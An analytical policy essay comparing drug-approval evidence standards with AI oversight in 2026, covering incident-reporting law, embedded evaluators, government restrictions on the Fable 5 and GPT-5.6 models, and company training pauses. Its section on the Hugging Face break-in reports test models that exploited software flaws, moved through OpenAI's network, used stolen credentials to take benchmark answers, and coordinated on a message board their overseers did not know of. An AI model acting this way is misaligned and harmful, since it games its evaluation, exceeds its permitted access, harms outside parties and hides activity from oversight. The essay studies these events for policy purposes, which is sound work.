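The trial that was meant to correct a mistake finished promptly with an unwelcome result, which a senior official set aside. The label was narrowed because of two deaths among more than 800 patients. Defenders of the drug can say this shows that the warning system worked. A trial with 63 treated boys had only about a 15 percent chance of showing a fatal reaction that strikes one patient in 400. But when the FDA approved the drug for older boys who could not walk, nobody had tested it in a large controlled trial of such boys.

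Results also came late for two Sarepta drugs similar to eteplirsen, the first of which the FDA approved in December 2019. Their joint confirmatory trial missed its main goal in November 2025, and Sarepta said it would ask for full approval anyway.

The FDA has since become harder to persuade about Duchenne. *FDA Should Demand Proof, Not Just Protein, for Duchenne* (Lee, 2026), an opinion piece, reports that by September 2026 the agency was asking for proof that microdystrophin predicts a benefit, and backs that demand. The FDA has good reason to ask, because a Pfizer gene therapy that also supplied a shortened dystrophin failed a large trial in 2024. *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy* (Wu, 2026) reports that in November the agency rejected Capricor's treatment for the second time, accusing the company of "serious data integrity violations". But the FDA is still open to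 gene therapy in general. In September it approved one as the first treatment for Sanfilippo syndrome type A, a fatal childhood brain disease (FDA, 2026). The therapy's maker had based its application on a surrogate measured in spinal fluid.

### Incident reports in place of a trial

No AI developer has to run a confirmatory trial. The nearest legal duty in the United States is to report accidents.

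Under California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The law covers four kinds of incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
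2. A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

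Most of these headings apply only if someone has been hurt. OpenAI's models injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so only the fourth heading could have required OpenAI to report the break-in. Lawyers could argue over whether exploiting a software flaw counts as deceiving the developer. A theft of model weights that has not yet led to an injury falls outside the list, although that may be the most useful time to warn people.

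A drug company has to say so if a confirmatory trial finds no benefit, but when an AI developer files no incident report, the model may be safe or the developer may have missed a problem. The public will learn little from the reports that are filed, because California is due to publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California carries out the law will matter for AI governance around the world.

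### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. The heads of leading companies promised to admit them in September 2026, and the White House accord contains a similar idea. The main reason for them, given in Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that tests of a finished model could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development. Much of the danger also depends on things a tester can't see from outside, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every copy of the model.

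GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that embedded evaluators stay permanently and publish detailed reports at least every three months. They should first examine how a company monitors its own AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. They also need a clear way to raise an alarm. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to disprove a developer's specific safety claims, which would make their work more like a clinical trial.

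Amodei writes that Anthropic is already working with embedded evaluators. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman pledged in September.

If they get that access, embedded evaluators will see more than the FDA, which mostly reads what a company submits, but they will still have far less power. The FDA's reviewers had access to the Elevidys data and reached a firm conclusion, and a single official could still overrule them. The company under assessment can overrule an embedded evaluator, and it also decides whether to invite the evaluator back. Apollo concedes that the evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in decisions. Apollo is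 one of the groups doing this work, so it has some interest in calling the work necessary, but it has no interest in admitting that the work might achieve little.

### How often a released model comes back

No agency seems to count AI models withdrawn on safety grounds, but few cases are well known. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, after users taught it to post racist messages. In 2022 Meta took down the public demo of Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it made things up, but left the weights available for download. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update that had made GPT-4o flatter users. In June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 because the US government ordered it to.

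None of these withdrawals followed a study the developer had promised at release. In three of them the fault was obvious to users within days, and in the fourth the government acted on national security grounds. By comparison, companies or the FDA withdrew about one in five accelerated cancer indications, usually because a trial had failed or never produced the proof. AI models may have fewer faults serious enough to justify a recall. But with no planned study, a fault that users don't notice could stay in a model until its developer replaced it anyway.

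### Who would have to prove what

Before an American official could stop a dangerous model, Congress would have to decide who bears the burden of proof. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei proposed something close to the drug rule. He compared AI with aircraft and wrote that a release "should be blocked or reversed" if the model failed to meet high safety standards.

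The draft bill that Anthropic then circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, was much weaker. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to make a detailed case to a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the independent evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that a block would do to the developer and its users, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model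 on the market.

Even after a drug is on sale, the FDA must withdraw it if new evidence means that it is no longer shown to be safe. The law requires an "imminent hazard" only for suspending a drug at once and holding the hearing afterwards. The government used that power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug. Anthropic's draft, by contrast, made imminence a condition for any block at all.

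The difference matters most when evidence is ambiguous, as it usually is for AI. Suppose officials begin with a 10 percent suspicion that a model is dangerous, and then learn of an incident that is five times as likely with a dangerous model as with a safe one. Their suspicion should rise to

(0.1 × 5) / (0.1 × 5 + 0.9) = 36%

No regulator would say that a drug with a 36 percent chance of being dangerous had been shown to be safe. But if a court asks whether danger is more likely than not, a 36 percent chance is not enough for the government to win. The government would need a second such incident, which would raise the probability to 74 percent. Even then, it would have to show that the harm was large and imminent.

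After its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had reasons to be wary of giving the government a stronger power to halt models. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal lobbying, told critics that this power is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He compared Anthropic's draft bill with workplace safety law, under which officials ask a court to stop an imminent danger. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply and rejects the comparison because a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He wants the government to be able to block a model first and defend the decision in court soon afterwards. The court review would address much of the worry about abuse, but a developer could still lose weeks of sales to a block that was later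 overturned.

Cimino said Anthropic would rewrite the parts of the draft that override state laws, and he was open to changing the risk thresholds. The closest thing to a later version is the outline in Amodei's essay of 30 November, whose five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly response outside Anthropic.

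The main rival to Anthropic's draft is the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, though Congress has passed neither. The Act's requirements vary with the size of the developer and include independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Hashim considers the Act much stronger than Anthropic's draft, partly because it sets standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves under the draft. One lawyer he cites expects evaluators under the draft to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audit. Hashim thinks Anthropic's draft has better provisions on security and on models that escape their developers' control.

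### Evidence about a model that is no longer sold

A confirmatory trial of a cancer drug takes about three years, and the drug is usually still in use when it ends. AI models don't stay in use that long. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had released Fable 5.2 by November. If a developer replaces its main model every six months, a three-year study of one model will end when its sixth successor is on sale.

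Evidence that arrives after an AI model's release can still be useful. A developer often trains a new model with much the same methods and data as the last, so a fault in one is a reason to look for it in the next. People who have downloaded a model's weights may also keep using it for years. But a developer can always reply that it has fixed the problem in the current version, and outsiders would need another study to check whether it had. A drug company can't answer a failed trial that way, because a changed drug needs new evidence.

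A good argument for the embedded evaluators is that a company's monitoring habits, security and handling of bad results change more slowly than its models, so a report on them stays useful for longer.

### What use by millions can reveal

Developers have a strong counterargument that ordinary use is itself a far bigger test than any laboratory could run. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million. Testers who try 10,000 conversations have a 1 percent chance of seeing it. If the public holds 100 million conversations a day, it will happen about 100 times on the first day. A developer that watches closely can find and repair the fault within a week, whereas a drug company cannot repair a drug that patients have already swallowed.

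The reply works for faults that are frequent enough to show up, easy to recognise and individually small, but not for a catastrophe, where the first case is the harm the test was supposed to prevent. It also fails for criminal use, because criminals who find that a model helps them won't report it. For slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, having many users doesn't help without a comparison group, because some of them would have become lonelier or more troubled without it.

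AI developers could have such a group more cheaply than any drug company. They already give different versions of a model to randomly chosen users to see which one people prefer, and they could do the same to measure harm. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A trial would need about 290,000 users in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 0.15 to 0.18 percent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so both groups together would be less than a thousandth of them.

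Such signs are only a surrogate for what happens to people after they close the application, and some users would object to being part of an experiment. But a company that gives a new model to everyone at once exposes far more people to the same unknown risk and has no comparison group. Such a trial could produce results in weeks, while the model was still on sale.

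## When the same pressures raised the bar

Rivalry, national security and impatient users usually favour an earlier release, but in 2026 developers and officials still sometimes demanded more evidence. Between June and November, the US government forced one AI model off the market and limited the launch of another. OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their own training, and the Chinese developer Moonshot deliberately made a model worse at hacking.

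### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. It shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, to defend software. Fable 5 had stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for help with cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be far from anything dangerous. Before the launch, testers attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

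Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, was also testing the model. Its researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to point out software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. They told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass during a call with White House officials on another subject. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

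On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m. they gave it 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a "national security threat" without giving details, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an export order that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had cut off everyone by 10 p.m.

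That evening, Anthropic objected that the evidence was too thin. The government had described the bypass only verbally, and it seemed to consist of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws in the demonstration Anthropic reviewed were minor and already known. The company did not think a "narrow potential jailbreak" justified recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It warned that the same standard would stop nearly every new frontier model.

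Anthropic's later tests support the objection. Every model it tried, including the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it.

Trump's adviser David Sacks responded for the government on Saturday, writing that the administration had acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem. Another source, who knew the government's thinking, complained of a "lack of seriousness" and said that a prompt fix or pause would have prevented the order.

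Officials also had older worries. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, then added about 50 more, according to press reports that Herrera and Nolan cite. One addition was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was already asking for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so the bypass may have triggered the order without being the main reason for it.

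### What a narrow bypass can prove

Anthropic's defence is a marginal-risk argument, because it compares Fable 5 with other available models. It is better than most such arguments because the company named the models and ran the same task on them. A developer that cites its rivals' poor safeguards usually can't see those safeguards.

The bypass was weak evidence because testers find narrow bypasses in almost every model. Suppose officials put the chance that Fable 5's safeguards were dangerously weak at 10 percent. If testers would find such a bypass in 95 percent of models with dangerously weak safeguards and 90 percent of models with sound ones, the discovery should raise that chance only to

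(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 10.5%

Officials could reply that they didn't need much evidence, because they could lift a suspension but could not undo an attack on a bank. If a needless suspension does 1 unit of harm and leaving a dangerous model online does 50, suspending it makes sense whenever the chance of danger is above about 2 percent. The reasoning is sound, but 10 percent was already well above that threshold, so on these numbers the officials should have stopped the launch. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the officials had known the launch date and had not objected.

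The FDA has also halted products quickly, but on stronger evidence. When it asked Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys, three patients had died after receiving the company's gene therapies. Anthropic knew of no harm from any bypass of Fable 5.

The order was also not based on a published standard, so a company had no test it could pass to show that its model was safe enough. Charlie Bullock, of the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress did not design the export powers for AI models that people use online.

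### The security executives' letter

The first organised demand for Fable 5's return came on Sunday 14 June, two days after the shutdown. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led a group of security executives and researchers who wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. More than 40 people had signed by that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and SC Media later counted over 100.

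*An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* argued that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" while China's models were only months behind. It said that other models, including a Chinese one, could reproduce what Amazon had found. Any model that writes secure code must also be able to judge whether code is insecure. Stamos told Axios that Fable 5 could show that a flaw was exploitable, but that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully automatic attacks.

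Like the patients who had campaigned for AIDS drugs, the signatories faced a serious threat and believed that a regulator's caution was making it worse. Unlike a patient with no other treatment, however, they still had models that, by their own account, could do the task in dispute. Having those models made the order look pointless but also their need less urgent.

They wanted any rules to rest on scientific evaluations, come from a democratic process, and give a company time to fix a problem. They did not ask the government to accept weaker evidence. In this they were closer to the AIDS activists who learned trial design than to those who wanted every patient to be free to choose.

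Nobody has shown that the letter changed the decision. Anthropic's technical staff were already in Washington on the Sunday it appeared, and the talks stalled two days later. In ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models*, Keven Knight, who runs the security company Talion, said officials had their own reason to hurry: with China advancing, America could not keep restricting the models for much longer.

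### The terms of the return

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic made several changes and promises:

- It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding.
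- It will give government testers earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share its new safeguards for testing.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.

The government's testing centre, CAISI, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic. If so, the government's own experts thought highly of the safeguards that the order had treated as inadequate. But Anthropic, whose safeguards CAISI was assessing, is the only public source for that assessment.

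Anthropic had reason to accept the terms even if it thought the order was wrong. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the government's ability to switch off the company's models put that plan at risk. Some customers also became wary. A manager at the software security company Black Duck told ITPro of a "chilling effect" on security teams, who now knew that a model they relied on could suddenly become unavailable worldwide.

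The episode also led Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to start drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity. Anthropic's proposal has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's bypass would score low on the first. But the baseline for that criterion includes other AI models, so the same jailbreak will score lower as those models improve, even if it is no less dangerous.

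### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

The government treated OpenAI's next model more mildly. In late June two White House offices asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. It was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). No one had reported a bypass this time, but a source said officials stepped in because the model's abilities were "Mythos-like".

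The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. OpenAI complied because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release, but it objected publicly. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued that such a process should not become the norm because it "keeps the best tools from users", including people who defend networks.

That release came 13 days later, on 9 July. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Neither side published a list of the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether the review made the model safer. The review also frustrated some users. One software executive who had tried GPT-5.6 early wrote that when he lost access, he "quickly started to go insane without it".

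Officials and OpenAI both concentrated on what customers might do with GPT-5.6. The most serious incident involving it began inside OpenAI.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing Sol and a more capable prototype on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. To measure their full ability, it had reduced their tendency to refuse and switched off the safeguards that customers' copies have. OpenAI (2026) describes how the models then went after the answers:

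1. The test environment let them install software only through an internal server. They found an unknown flaw in that server's software and exploited it.
2. They moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine connected to the internet.
3. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to ExploitGym.
4. They used stolen credentials and further unknown flaws to enter its systems, and took the solutions from its database.

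They also used exposed credentials to get into accounts on four other services. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), thousands of agents (copies of the models working on their own) had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board. OpenAI had not known about the board.

The break-in also casts doubt on the evidence behind the release of GPT-5.6. In June, OpenAI reported that Sol could find flaws in two web browsers but did not build a complete working attack on its own. A few weeks later, Sol took part in a real attack on a well-defended company. The prototype may have done the hardest work, but the June tests had not led anyone to expect this.

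### OpenAI's slowdown in August

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company was pausing any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

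Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It said it had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It gave both the break-in and Astra's early results as reasons. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

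The continuing burden may matter more than the pause. OpenAI now monitors all training and evaluation in which its strongest models use tools, and estimates that this adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to stop the work. Experts told Fortune that investigating the break-in had probably used another $4 million to $15 million of computing power.

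Outsiders could check only part of this. Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days in total at OpenAI, unpaid. They studied how the models had behaved during the break-in, but their remit did not cover OpenAI's planned repairs. Forlini found it hard to say whether the new controls were adequate.

The slowdown soon ended. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The phased launch began two days later, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era", meaning artificial general intelligence (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). The launch came less than four weeks after the first warning.

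OpenAI did use the time. In a new test modelled on the break-in, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56 percent of runs when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, although a model that recognised the test could have produced the same result. The launch also followed a published rule. OpenAI had defined the Critical level in advance, reported that Astra had reached it, and strengthened its safeguards before the release. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that the company was already rewriting the framework containing the rule.

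### Restraint without a known accident

Four days before OpenAI disclosed its slowdown, Anthropic had said it didn't need to slow down if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. By November it had changed its mind and postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage of Amodei's essay in which he gives the purpose as better protection against theft of the model's weights and better alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision.

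*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks and that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. Anthropic's current products are unaffected.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project's model suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. The effect is so much smaller than the delay because Anthropic continues its research in the meantime and can start training in January with better methods than it had in November.

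The smaller figure is the right measure of how much time the delay gives the rest of the world, but it is less relevant to Anthropic's stated purpose. If better security prevents a foreign intelligence service from stealing the new model in February, the delay will have been worth far more than three days. Outsiders can't yet see whether security has improved.

Moonshot gave up some capability instead of time by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. It did this to limit misuse, and the model scored lower on a hacking test as a result.

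It is the easiest of these measures to check, at least in part. Moonshot published the weights, so anyone can measure what the model can do, though outsiders have no version trained on the missing material to compare it with. Publishing the weights also makes the measure less durable, because people who download the model can train it on the missing material.

### Do bars rise only after harm?

One theory is that evidence bars rise after visible harm and fall between scares. The 1962 drug law fits the first half, because it took thalidomide to get it through Congress. The cases from 2026 fit less neatly:

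| Case | What prompted it | How long it held something back | What outlasted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 order | A reported bypass | 19 days | A stricter classifier and a promise of earlier government testing |
| GPT-5.6 preview | Abilities close to those of Mythos | 13 days | Changes that nobody has listed |
| OpenAI's slowdown | The break-in and Astra's test results | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | Monitoring and isolation of research systems |
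| Anthropic's delay | A higher standard of its own | At least six weeks | Not yet known |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Concern about misuse | No delay reported | Weaker hacking skills, unless users retrain the model |
| 1962 drug law | Thousands of children with birth defects | Every new drug, until its maker has proof | The maker's burden of proof |

Only OpenAI's slowdown clearly followed damage, and test results also helped prompt it. In the other cases, people acted on what a model might do. Showing what a model could do seems to have had some of the effect that injured children had in 1962. In his June essay, Amodei wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had "become undeniable", and his main example was the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, not an accident.

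But the later decisions came during a run of incidents. By August, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed security incidents involving their models, and members of Congress were pushing an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). Even if no incident of its own led to Anthropic's November delay, that summer's incidents across the industry may have been part of the reason for it.

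Six months is too short to show whether standards fall between scares, but one earlier event fits that theory. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, before Mythos Preview and the break-in. The holds were also brief, although several controls outlasted them. Outside testing has not grown steadily either. ITPro notes a report that Anthropic withheld a later model, Mythos 5.1, from Britain's AI Security Institute, which had never before missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

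The history of drug approval suggests a better version of the theory, that a bar may follow whichever harm people can see at the time. Forgetting thalidomide does not fully explain why the FDA lowered its bar in 1992. AIDS activists had made the deaths of waiting patients as visible as thalidomide's injuries once were. The Fable 5 episode also fits. Within two days of the shutdown, security teams could name the tool they had lost, but nobody could point to an attack that the shutdown had prevented.

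The 1962 standard lasted after public attention faded largely because Congress had written it into law. No company could drop it, and the FDA needed new legal authority to relax parts of it. The 2026 measures lack that protection. OpenAI can rewrite its framework, and the federal review of new models is voluntary and confidential. Even an export order can be short-lived. In Scientific American, the legal scholar Peter Swire compared the Fable 5 order to the strict American controls on encryption exports in the early 1990s, many of which the Clinton administration loosened within the decade.

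### Conviction or strategy

The companies may have had motives other than responding to harm. Their leaders may have believed the risk had become too high, or they may have wanted to look responsible while governments were writing the rules.

Sacks made the second charge long before any of these events, in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms, doubted that the company's calls for a global slowdown were genuine. He told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*).

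The Fable 5 order is evidence against the idea that Anthropic had captured its regulator, since the company lost its best model for 19 days and fought the decision. But Anthropic afterwards asked for strong regulation that would apply equally to its competitors. A firm that had just met a costly standard would want this whether it cared about safety or only about competing with its rivals.

OpenAI's monitoring is hard to explain as publicity, because it uses computing power every day and few people outside the company can see it. But OpenAI also had practical reasons for it. Another break-in would have badly damaged a company that was expected to sell shares to the public. Several of its senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause.

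Anthropic's delay fits both explanations. Moving 100 skilled people is a real sacrifice, but Amodei announced it in an essay mainly about the legislation he wanted, and the estimated effect on dangerous capabilities is small. Moonshot had little hope of shaping American law, though it may have wanted to reassure foreign customers.

Motives matter most when restraint becomes hard to sustain. A leader who believes in a delay will extend it if the safety work is unfinished, but one who mainly wants to look responsible has little to gain from a second month. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", because companies have so far slowed down only through ad hoc decisions. Anthropic's delay will be a small test. If the company starts training in January, outsiders won't know whether the security work was finished unless an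 independent evaluator has seen it and is free to publish the answer.
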